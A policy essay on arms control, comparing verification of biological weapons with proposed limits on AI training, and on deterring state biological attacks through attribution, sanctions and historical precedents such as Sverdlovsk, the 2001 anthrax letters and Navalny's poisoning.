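Volpe's "dead zone" comes from a theory he developed with Jane Vaynman, also a political scientist. Their paper *Dual Use Deception* (2023) begins with a dilemma in arms control. Each government wants to see enough to catch the other cheating, but neither wants to expose its own secrets.

How hard this is depends partly on how easily outsiders can tell military use from civilian use. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, so a rival can count warships from a distance. If military and civilian versions look alike, or an owner can quickly convert one into the other, inspectors have to get much closer. The difficulty also depends on how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks, but an inspector in a drone factory may learn about many products that the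 treaty does not cover.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Best prospects for a treaty (long-range missiles since 1970) | Governments rely on their own intelligence or on limited inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | A treaty needs close inspections, which governments may accept (nuclear material) | The "dead zone" (biology since 1953, cyber weapons) |

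Nuclear material is hard to classify as civilian or military because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. Governments still accept inspectors because nuclear technology has few other uses and an inspection reveals little else. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their civilian nuclear industry, but they raised no concerns about wider military risks. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

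Biology fails both tests, because its military and civilian uses look alike and its civilian uses are widespread. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies and found five that are or were in the dead zone. Biology is the only one of the five that governments limited by treaty while it was in that zone, and the treaty has no inspections.

A technology can move from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in underground silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the two countries agreed to limit them without inspections. Biology moved the other way, as molecular biology gave it many more civilian uses.

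The theory explains less about biology than the label "dead zone" suggests. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same scores because the military uses of both are few, hard to recognise and surrounded by many civilian ones. Yet countries agreed to inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention after chemical companies pressed for limits that would protect their trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe themselves rate biology as only moderate support for their theory. The technology made the 2001 protocol hard to negotiate, but political choices also contributed to its failure.

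They expect AI to fall in the dead zone too. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and a government that opened the code to inspectors could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. But they did not include AI among the 24 technologies they tested, and they left out components such as microprocessors, which most AI proposals would have inspectors count.

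### Limits on training

The most developed proposals concern training, when a company or government uses many chips at once to create a model. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing, and ban any that were undeclared. AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing centres would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if the two did not match.

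Daley's agreement would only give each side warning of what the other was training. It would not limit how powerful a model could be. He thinks the agreement could appeal to both sides if neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

Campaigners for a pause in AI development want a hard limit on the computing used to train models. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop training above such a limit. Manufacturers would build the limit into their chips and restrict how many could work together. Operators would need licences, a global registry would track the chips, sellers would check their customers, and governments could set production quotas. They concede that some of the hardware is not ready and that political support may be missing.

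### Licences, shared tests and incident channels

Governments could also control a model after training by requiring a licence to send its weights abroad. The American framework of January 2025 would have required one for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had already published the weights. No other country had agreed to the framework. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add technical locks that restrict where a model can be deployed.

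Shared evaluations require less of governments. Two countries can compare how they test models for dangerous abilities, run the same tests, or exchange the results. Each step reveals more than the last about what a country's models can do. An incident channel lets one government directly warn another that a model has escaped control or been misused. It requires no inspections, but both sides have to agree on what counts as an incident and be willing to report embarrassing ones.

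### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have so far chosen the less demanding measures. After President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a channel for incidents and regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the US one refers to the technology as "super intelligence".

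On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country would then learn how the other tests its models, but not necessarily the results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and not to let AI take major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of China's state news agency, which said only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. If the leaders did make the more specific promise, holding either of them to it would be hard without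 an agreed text.

The rivalry continued even as Trump and Xi met. A new American rule against Chinese companies using advanced chips remotely took effect the same day. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The day after the meeting, Trump said the two countries could create safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

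None of the steps announced by late November limits what either country may train or publish. No government would use the incident channel to report its own weapons programme, but the channel could still help against terrorism, for example if one government learned that a group was using a model to plan a biological attack.

### The controls side by side

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Biological export controls | AI chip controls | Proposed AI agreements |
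|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thing controlled** | Agents, toxins and delivery equipment meant for hostile use | Listed organisms, toxins and equipment, and any goods for a suspect buyer | Advanced chips and large-scale remote use of them | Large training runs and, in some versions, model weights |
| **Physical choke point** | None | A few specialised machines | Advanced chips | Advanced chips, large data centres and their power supply |
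| **Number of suppliers** | Very many laboratories and companies | Many for common equipment, few for specialised machines | Few, though China makes its own chips | Few chipmakers and few developers of the largest models |
| **What an inspector can see** | Nothing, as there are no inspectors | Licensing officers see the goods, the buyer and the stated use | Officials see sales and licence applications, but rarely what a chip is doing | Chip inventories, power use and records of training |
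| **Peaceful use** | Allowed, with a promise to share knowledge and equipment | Allowed, often with a licence | Restricted for some countries, even for civilian work | Allowed below a threshold; declared or banned above it |
| **Private firms' role** | Bound only through national law | Apply for licences and report suspicions | Apply for licences and check customers | Keep records, admit inspectors and possibly alter their chips |
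| **Enforcement** | Complaint to the UN Security Council, subject to veto | National penalties | American penalties | Undecided; ideas include closer inspection and loss of market access |
| **What escapes** | Secret work in civilian laboratories | Domestic production and trained scientists | Small models, other countries' chips and downloaded weights | Small models, hidden or divided training runs and copied weights |

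Private firms matter more to AI agreements than they did to the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas companies lead in AI and change their products faster than diplomats negotiate. A company that opposes an AI treaty could obstruct the checks that the treaty depends on. American firms' fear of industrial espionage helped to defeat the biological protocol, and AI companies would have at least as much confidential information to protect.

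Critics call both AI and biological controls unfair. Gupta and Reddie object that chip controls sort countries by their alliances and place in the supply chain rather than by evidence that they are building weapons. They argue that for poorer countries, this kind of security means enforced technological underdevelopment. Non-aligned governments make a similar complaint about the Australia Group. Under the BWC, these countries at least receive a promise of peaceful exchange in return for giving up biological weapons, while a ceiling on AI training would offer them only safety.

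### Before and after training

AI is easier to monitor than biology until a large model has been trained. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips uses a great deal of electricity, needs cooling and depends on a few suppliers. A small biological weapons programme has none of these features. For ease of monitoring, Daley therefore places large-scale computing between missile silos, which satellites can detect, and biotechnology.

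Inspecting the inside of a data centre is difficult because one computing cluster may serve scientists, customers, spies and soldiers. An inspector who checked how its chips were connected and what they were doing might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and which sites did secret work. Daley wants monitoring systems to report only whether a country is complying, and to let that country check what data they keep. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

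He also expects disputes over inspection to escalate. A government that fears spying will hand over less data, which makes its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's politicians will then demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. The biological protocol ran into much the same problem in 2001.

AI controls lose most of their advantage over biological ones once a model has been trained, because the finished model is a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Copying a model can transfer more than publishing a scientific paper does. Readers of a paper still lack the skills of the team that wrote it, but a copied model gives the same answers on any suitable computer. Its user may need laboratory skills to act on those answers, but does not need to know how to build the model. An inspector who discovers a banned training run after someone has copied the model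 is therefore too late to prevent its spread.

Inspectors also lack a reliable way to measure what a finished model can do. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, and allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Tests of AI models can reveal some abilities, but researchers have no comparable measurement that experts on both sides would accept as proof.

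Choosing a threshold is also difficult. James Lewis of CEPA notes that the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export control group, can use range and payload as limits, and he doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to set equally durable ones. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing, so a ceiling that is strict today may be loose in two years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the ceiling whenever a model matches the previous best with less computing. A limit on training would still miss abilities that models gain afterwards by using more computing power on each answer.

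The BWC defines weapons by their purpose, so it needs no thresholds. Gupta and Reddie propose a definition for AI that includes purpose but also covers any system already capable of serious harm, whatever its developer intended. A tool that could design a new pathogen would count as weaponised under their definition even if a vaccine laboratory had built it, whereas under the BWC it is lawful until someone uses it for a weapon. With a capability test, inspectors would not have to prove intent, but the restrictions would also cover useful medical tools, and governments would have to agree on which tests to run.

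### Cheating and one-sided limits

Critics of AI arms control think the choice of measurement matters little if one side intends to cheat. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours an agreement because American courts would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would let Chinese ones ignore it. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so a general slowdown would help it catch up. They would rather deny China the technology and develop American AI as fast as possible. Lewis says that in earlier talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

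Dodge and Hochberg rely on German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and on the Soviet Union's poor record with arms control. They say the former Allies knew what Germany was doing but lacked the will to stop it, so better inspections would not have helped. The Soviet biological programme, which grew after Moscow signed the BWC, supports their argument more directly. Dodge and Hochberg also warn that a country that obeys a treaty learns less about the weapons it has given up than a country that cheats.

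Cheating could do more damage under an AI ceiling than it did under the BWC. The United States expected to lose little by giving up biological weapons, but a ceiling on training would hold back a valuable industry. This difference strengthens the objection to the Pause Button, but the objection applies less to Daley's agreement, which would let both countries continue as long as they declared what they were doing.

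Daley accepts that even this may be too much for a country that expects a lasting lead, since a warning would help its rival respond. Trump's remark that whoever wins in AI "wins" suggests that he may see the contest this way. But closed models lead open-weight ones, the best of which are mostly Chinese, by about four months, which is a weak reason to expect a permanent monopoly.

Supporters of arms control reply that adversaries have reached useful agreements in the past and can begin technical work before they trust each other. Daley gives the example of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later used its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI would require much shorter rounds of testing.

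Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for an AI treaty, and suggest voluntary exchanges of information in the meantime. The BWC's annual declarations, which nobody checks, give little reason to expect such exchanges to work well.

The critics' alternative is also weak for biology, because chip controls miss the same small design tools that a treaty on large training runs would miss. Dodge and Hochberg write about AI as a source of national power in general, and their policy might work better for that purpose.

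### Whether an agreement could reach small biological models

Negotiators sometimes get a treaty by leaving out whatever is hardest to check. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. An AI agreement could easily do the same by covering large data centres and leaving out biological design tools, which are harder to check.

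Simple arithmetic shows why these tools are so hard to include. Let C be the number of operations needed to train a model, r the number that one chip usefully performs each second, and t the training time in seconds. Then:

chips needed = C ÷ (r × t)

The table applies the formula to the two thresholds in the 2023 American executive order and to a ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention. The figures are for 30 days of training on Nvidia H100 chips, each working at 40% of its top speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

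| Threshold | Operations | Chips needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| General models, 2023 order | 10^26 | about 96,000 |
| Possible ceiling in an agreement | 10^25 | about 9,600 |
| Biological models, 2023 order | 10^23 | about 96 |

A monitor looking for training runs of 10^25 operations can focus on a limited number of very large sites. To catch runs of 10^23, it would have to watch anyone with about 100 chips, or 50 for twice as long, including many universities and companies with no connection to weapons. Some useful biological models take even less computing to train. Limits low enough to cover these models would therefore put inspectors back in the dead zone, where they must look closely at a large part of the civilian economy to find very little.

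Lewis would prefer to add to existing treaties such as the BWC. He has suggested, among other things, that the leaders of the United States, China and Russia promise not to use AI to develop advanced biological weapons. The BWC already forbids this, so the promise would add political weight but no way to check compliance. He thought the three leaders were unlikely to make it. But according to Global Times, they issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that nobody can win a nuclear war, so a similar statement on biology is at least conceivable.

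Goldsmith suggests that the United States share intelligence on dangerous open-source projects, even with China, and seek common standards for screening laboratory work, because no government wants terrorists to use an open biological model. Governments may find it easier to cooperate against terrorists than to restrain themselves. But an American warning about a dangerous model would also alert any Chinese weapons scientist who had not noticed it.

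Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments in the dead zone regulate how others use a technology rather than who possesses it. This idea could apply to publishing model weights. If the United States and China promised not to let their developers publish the most dangerous biological models, neither would need to inspect the other's laboratories, because anyone can see what is published. The promise would pass both of Vaynman and Volpe's tests far more easily than a limit on training would.

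The promise would still be difficult to keep. The governments would have to agree on which models are too dangerous, and many of the developers are university scientists who routinely publish their work. Someone could also release a model anonymously. The promise would not affect a government that secretly trained a model for its own weapons scientists. It would mainly help keep such models from weaker states and small groups.

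## Deterring states by the threat of punishment

A government that trains its own AI models and makes its own laboratory equipment can avoid most of the controls on both. Other governments can still threaten to punish it for having or using biological weapons. RAND (2026) argues that a state programme may be more likely to respond to more serious consequences or a greater chance of being caught than to limits on materials and information.

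### Use and possession

It is easier to deter a government from using biological weapons than from possessing them. An attack leaves patients and samples to examine, and the victim has good reason to look for the culprit. The only evidence of a hidden programme may be a defector's account or an intercepted message, which an intelligence agency may not want to reveal. Possession is also harder to punish severely, because many governments would accept military action against a state that had killed thousands of people with a disease, but few would accept it over a suspicious laboratory, especially after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons it no longer had.

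A state has to keep a weapons programme hidden for as long as it runs, while an attacker may have to survive only one investigation. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme has a 5% chance of exposure each year. The chance of exposure within n years is then 1 − 0.95^n, or about 40% over ten years and 64% over twenty. A leader may ignore this risk if exposure would probably come under a successor, or if he expects no penalty. Western governments did not punish Moscow when defectors revealed the Soviet programme.

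Gregory Lewis argues in Paxton and Yassif's collection that better attribution could discourage governments from pursuing biological weapons as well as from using them. A weapon meant for secret attacks is less useful to a government that expects investigators to trace the attacks to it. The argument is weaker for a government that wants a last resort in case an enemy is about to overthrow it, because by then it would hardly care whether it was identified as the attacker.

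### What governments have threatened

The most severe threat is nuclear retaliation. In *Deterrence without destruction*, Siegmann (2024) notes that the United States, Britain, France and Russia all reserve the right to use nuclear weapons to deter some non-nuclear attacks. In 2021, Britain promised not to use them against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but kept the option open if chemical or biological weapons made it necessary. The American policy of 2010 similarly ruled out a nuclear response to a biological attack by most non-nuclear states, but reserved the right to reconsider as biotechnology advanced. Strategists call this calculated ambiguity, meaning that an enemy cannot rule out a nuclear response even though the government has not promised one.

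Siegmann thinks that nuclear threats are poorly suited to deterring biological attacks, because they rely on the victim being able to identify the attacker quickly. She also fears that extending them to biological attacks would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Finally, she questions whether such threats have worked, since governments still accuse one another of having biological programmes. This last argument is weaker, because the threats are meant to prevent attacks, and a government can keep a programme for years without attacking anyone.

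Threats of sanctions are more believable because governments impose them often. A 1991 American law requires the president to impose sanctions on any country that he determines has used chemical or biological weapons illegally, or has made substantial preparations to do so. A second, harsher round follows after three months unless the country meets conditions that include accepting inspections. The United States has applied the law to Syria, North Korea, Russia and Sudan, each time over chemical weapons. Governments have also restricted trade to punish suspected possession. In 2020 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to branches of a Russian military institute that it linked to biological weapons. The restrictions probably did Russia little harm, because a military laboratory under suspicion could not have relied on American suppliers anyway.

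Prosecution targets the people responsible instead of the whole country. In 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court added the use of biological weapons to its list of war crimes, but the change binds only those that ratify it. Russia, China and the United States do not belong to the court. Amanda Moodie Muldowney suggests in Paxton and Yassif's collection that national courts could use universal jurisdiction, which lets them try certain grave crimes committed abroad, but she warns that such cases take a long time. French judges issued a warrant for Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, in 2023, ten years after the chemical attacks it concerned. France's highest court cancelled the warrant in 2025 because Assad had been head of state when the judges issued it, but they remained free to issue another.

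### When a threat is strong enough

A threat of punishment should deter an attack if the attacker expects to lose more from the response than to gain from the attack:

a × r × C > q × B

On the left, a is the chance that the victim and its allies attribute the attack, r is the chance that they respond if they attribute it, and C is what the attacker loses from that response. On the right, q is the chance that the attack works and B is what the attacker gains if it works. B and C can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

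Suppose that a is 0.6, r is 0.3 and C is 60. The expected cost is 0.6 × 0.3 × 60 = 10.8. If the attack has an even chance of working (q = 0.5) and success is worth 30, the expected gain is 15, so the threat does not deter the attack. Raising r to 0.5 increases the expected cost to 18, which is enough to deter it. The table shows two other changes to this invented case.

| Case | a | r | C | Expected cost | Expected gain | Result |
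|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.3 | 60 | 10.8 | 15 | Fails |
| Greater will to respond | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 18 | 15 | Holds |
| Better attribution | 0.9 | 0.3 | 60 | 16.2 | 15 | Holds |
| Harsher but less believable threat | 0.6 | 0.05 | 200 | 6 | 15 | Fails |

The last row shows the weakness of a nuclear threat. The penalty is more than three times as large, but the attacker doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Usually r falls as C rises. It also depends on the strength of the evidence, because a government that is only fairly sure who attacked it will hesitate to start a war.

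All the values in the formula are the attacker's own estimates. A country with excellent investigators gains no deterrence from them if its enemies think they are poor, so the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) recommends that the United States publicly demonstrate its ability to trace an attack. The formula gives a penalty ten years away the same weight as an immediate one, although few leaders would. Better defences can also make deterrence easier by reducing q.

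The formula leaves out harm that the attacker might do to itself. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue in Paxton and Yassif's collection that a pathogen that could cause a pandemic is useless as a weapon, because nobody can keep it away from the attacker's own people. This harm does not depend on anyone tracing the attack or being willing to retaliate. A rational government should take it into account, unless the government believes it can protect its own population. But the argument does not cover toxins or diseases that rarely spread between people, which states have mostly chosen as weapons.

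### From an outbreak to an accusation

Investigators first have to recognise that an outbreak may be deliberate. The Belfer Center's warning signs include an engineered organism, an unusual pattern of illness among people, animals or plants, and a credible threat beforehand. None is conclusive, since natural epidemics can also be unusual. Investigators then need early samples, a record of how the disease spread, and reference material from laboratories to compare with the samples.

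Police need to preserve samples for a trial, while doctors want to share them widely to develop treatments. The American government has a protocol for settling such disputes, but no single federal authority oversees it. The Belfer Center also reports that in 2025 the US health department withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, mostly from grants that supported disease monitoring and laboratory testing. A court blocked those grant cuts in 23 states and the District of Columbia. Poorer monitoring makes it harder to tell an unusual outbreak from a gap in the data.

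Investigators who trace a pathogen to a laboratory may still be unable to prove who released it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) mentions Britain's 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak among the events whose origins investigators struggled to establish. They traced the virus to a site at Pirbright in Surrey, where a government institute and a private company both worked, but could not prove which of them had released it. After an attack, investigators would also have to show whether a scientist had acted on government orders. That evidence would probably come from intelligence instead of a laboratory.

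Finally, the accuser has to convince other governments. In *Use of Attribution and Forensic Science in Addressing Biological Weapon Threats*, Bidwell and Bhatt argue that scientific findings influence decisions only if lawyers, policymakers, doctors, businesses and the media also find them credible. The accuser may have to expose its sources to persuade its allies.

Suppose that investigators have an 80% chance of completing each step once they reach it: recognising an attack, finding the laboratory, connecting it to a government and convincing allies. Their chance of completing all four is 0.8^4, or about 41%. With a = 0.41, even the more determined response in the table (r = 0.5, C = 60) produces an expected cost of only 12.3, less than the expected gain of 15.

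A false accusation can also do lasting damage. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as yellow rain, in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. United Nations experts could not confirm the charge. Matthew Meselson and other scientists later concluded that the yellow spots witnesses reported in South-East Asia were bee droppings. The United States never withdrew the accusation, but the episode gave other governments a reason to doubt later accusations.

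### How long attribution has taken

The 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The main evidence that a laboratory accident caused it had appeared by 1994, sooner than the Belfer Center implies when it says that attribution took nearly 20 years. American officials suspected a military laboratory within a year, but the Soviet story about tainted meat persuaded many outsiders, and Meselson himself thought it plausible. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged a military cause in 1992. In 1994 Meselson and colleagues published a map showing that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military site on a single day. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples despite the KGB's efforts to remove the evidence. Without them and the change of regime, the case might have remained open, and even after it was resolved, no country punished Russia.

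Investigators of the American anthrax letters, which killed five people in the autumn of 2001, had far more access. Some early news reports linked the spores to Iraq, but the FBI traced them to an American laboratory. It first pursued the wrong scientist, Steven Hatfill, who later received a settlement worth $5.8 million. In August 2008, almost seven years after the attacks, it named Bruce Ivins, a US Army biodefence researcher who had killed himself a few days earlier and so never stood trial. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. An investigation of a hostile state's laboratories could take longer than the FBI needed in its own country.

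The Navalny case was faster. The Russian opposition leader died in February 2024, and two years later Germany, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain announced that he had been poisoned. According to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026), someone had smuggled biological samples out of Russia. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement by Germany, France, The Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (2026), the five governments said that tests had conclusively confirmed the toxin epibatidine, but that poisoning was only "highly likely" to have caused his death. They blamed Russia because Navalny was in a Russian prison, where the state had "the means, motive and opportunity". Investigators of an outbreak in a large city could not identify the culprit this way.

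The five governments accused Russia of breaching both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the BWC, and reported the chemical breach to the OPCW. Russian officials dismissed the findings as "necro-propaganda". In November 2026, Britain cited the killing again in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, but announced no penalty for it. It did welcome a decision to improve the OPCW's ability to analyse biological toxins.

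| Event | Time to attribution | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, 1979 | 13 years to Yeltsin's admission, 15 to published proof | No penalty |
| US anthrax letters, 2001 | Almost 7 years | Suspect died before any trial |
| Navalny's death, 2024 | 2 years | Public accusation and a report to the OPCW |
| Salisbury nerve-agent attack, 2018 (chemical) | 8 days | Sanctions and the expulsion of about 150 Russian diplomats |

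Salisbury is the only case in which a coordinated penalty soon followed the attack, and the only one in which a government named a culprit within days, before anger had faded. The attack was unusually easy to attribute because Russia had developed the class of nerve agent used and the target was a former Russian spy.

Some events stay unexplained. More than six years after COVID-19 emerged, governments and scientists still disagree about its origin. In 2026 a technician died at an anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, and Russia attributed her death to pneumonia of unknown cause. Homeland Security News Wire's *Reading Russia's Silence* reports that Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University asked why the authorities isolated nearly 200 of her contacts if it was ordinary pneumonia. The incident shows how little outsiders can learn about an outbreak when the government controls the patients, the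 samples and the press, but it is not evidence of a weapon.

### The UN Secretary-General's mechanism

Accusations would be easier to believe if an independent body gathered the evidence. The UN General Assembly created a procedure for this in 1987, the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons. Any UN member can report a suspected attack. The Secretary-General can then send a team without a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto the investigation. Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance. The team interviews patients and witnesses, collects samples for laboratory analysis and reports its findings.

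According to the Belfer Center, the Secretary-General has used the mechanism three times, always for alleged chemical attacks. In the most recent case, in 2013, a team was already in Damascus investigating earlier allegations when rockets hit the suburb of Ghouta. The team confirmed within four weeks that the rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin. It did not say who had fired them, because its mandate was only to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons. In 2015 the Security Council created a separate body to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, which blamed the Syrian government for several of them. Russia vetoed the body's renewal in 2017.

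The mechanism has further limits for biological weapons. A team generally needs permission to enter a country, which a guilty government could refuse. A country attacked by another will probably admit the team, but the evidence that identifies the attacker may be in the attacker's own laboratories. The Belfer Center adds that the mechanism has no standing technical capacity for biological investigations, and the Center wants Congress to help pay for one.

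The mechanism also concentrates on events that already look deliberate, but a skilful biological attack might look natural for weeks. NTI has therefore proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism to quickly find the source of serious outbreaks of unknown origin. Governments might cooperate more readily because requesting such an inquiry would not accuse anyone. Investigators would still need early access, which China did not give those investigating COVID-19.

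### Why Iraq held back in 1991

Supporters of nuclear threats often point to the Gulf War. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents by January 1991, yet it used none of them, even as a US-led coalition destroyed much of its army.

On 9 January 1991, a week before the bombing of Iraq began, the US Secretary of State, James Baker, met Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. He brought a letter in which President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons. Bush did not mention nuclear weapons and had privately decided against using them. Baker later wrote that he deliberately left the impression that the US might use them. In 1995 Aziz told UN inspectors that Iraq had understood the warning as a nuclear threat and had not used its chemical or biological weapons because of it. Hussein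 Kamel gave a similar account after he defected.

Not everyone believes these accounts. Aziz had a reason to cite fear of a nuclear attack whether or not it was true, because it was a more dignified explanation for not using the weapons than their unreliability. Bush had threatened the same consequences for terrorism and for destroying Kuwait's oil fields, but Iraq still set fire to more than 600 oil wells. If the threat worked, it deterred only some of the acts it covered, perhaps because Saddam expected the Americans to be much angrier about a biological attack than about oil fires.

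The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the danger to Saddam's rule may have deterred him more than any nuclear threat. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so Saddam still had a regime to lose. Recordings later obtained by the Iraq Survey Group support the idea that he was keeping the weapons in reserve. In January 1991 he discussed having chemical and germ warheads ready for use against Israeli and Saudi cities on his orders. A march on Baghdad might have removed his reason for restraint, because the threat of overthrow only deters a leader who thinks he can still avoid it.

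Sagan also warns of a "commitment trap". A president who hints at nuclear retaliation and is then ignored may feel forced to carry it out to protect America's reputation. An ambiguous threat creates less of this pressure than an explicit promise, but still creates some.

Iraq may also have expected little from its biological weapons. The weapons were crude, coalition aircraft controlled the sky, and many coalition troops had protective suits and vaccines. Iraq's restraint suggests that a × r × C was larger than q × B, but it does not show whether this was because the penalty was high or because the expected gain was low. The case also provides little evidence about secret attacks. Everyone would have known who had launched a missile from Iraq, so a was close to 1.

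### AI-designed agents and AI investigators

AI could make an attacker harder to identify, but it also gives investigators new tools. Scientists leave recognisable traces in the DNA they engineer, such as their choice of components and how they join them. The Belfer Center describes a 2020 competition in which a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of engineered plasmids, the small rings of bacterial DNA widely used in research. In 2026 researchers reported that PlasmidGPT, a newer model trained on more than 153,000 engineered plasmids, also recognises patterns associated with particular laboratories.

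That accuracy is impressive for a first lead, but a system that is wrong almost one time in five could not justify retaliation by itself. It can also recognise only laboratories in its training data. The Belfer Center notes that public collections largely lack data from laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens, and that covering them would take datasets ten to a hundred times larger. A secret military laboratory would be the least likely to contribute. Software trained without its work might point to an innocent laboratory with similar habits, which would suit an attacker who wanted to shift the blame.

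The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former American politicians and officials, reviewed attribution in its late 2026 report *Seeking the Source*. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, the commission concluded that AI can already design novel biological threats and could design agents that existing attribution methods would miss. The first claim needs some caution, since nobody has publicly shown that an AI-designed human pathogen works. The commission also found that attribution has improved since 2001 but is not fully ready for another attack, and that AI can help it keep up. In July, the commission's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) had already called for investment in microbial forensics and attribution.

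AI would probably affect the stages of an investigation differently. An agent unlike anything in nature would be easier to recognise as artificial, which would remove the attacker's best excuse, that the outbreak was natural. But it might be harder to trace to a laboratory, because its design could reflect patterns typical of a widely used AI model more than the habits of the scientists who made it. The Belfer Center says it is still unclear whether AI could mask the usual signs of engineering, and urges governments to build their forensic tools before anyone learns how to use it that way.

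Deterrence also depends on the number of possible suspects. If only three governments could have made an agent, intelligence agencies know where to look. If an open-weight design tool lets thirty countries and several private groups make it, the same forensic evidence is much less useful for identifying the attacker. Restrictions on AI could therefore strengthen deterrence by keeping the list of suspects short, even when they fail to stop a capable state. A provider's records of who used a model might shorten the list further, though not if the attacker ran the model privately.

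### The record of impunity

Would-be violators can see that few of their predecessors were severely punished. After the Second World War the United States gave Shiro Ishii and his colleagues immunity in exchange for the results of their experiments on prisoners. The Soviet Union convicted 12 other Japanese servicemen at Khabarovsk in 1949, then built a far larger programme of its own. In 2002 a South African court acquitted Wouter Basson, who had run the country's programme. Iraq suffered severely, through sanctions and the demolition of its main production plant, but only after it had invaded a neighbour and lost a war. FDD's *Russia’s Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026) presents Navalny's death as a result of such impunity.

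Some supporters of deterrence reply that governments can choose to respond more reliably. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane want states to improve transparency, attribution and accountability together, so that violators are more likely to be exposed and face a clearer penalty. Siegmann suggests a coalition modelled on an existing partnership of countries against impunity for chemical attacks. Its members could agree on sanctions without risking a veto in the UN Security Council. This would make a response more likely only if members imposed the sanctions even when the culprit was an important trading partner.

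Another reply is that the unpunished cases are a poor guide to how states would respond to a mass attack. Most involved hidden programmes, an accident or the murder of one person. A government that had lost thousands of its citizens would be under enormous pressure to act, and a nuclear-armed one could do terrible damage. This argument is persuasive when it is obvious who attacked. If the attack were disguised, the government might face that pressure long before it had evidence of who was responsible, and might punish the wrong country.

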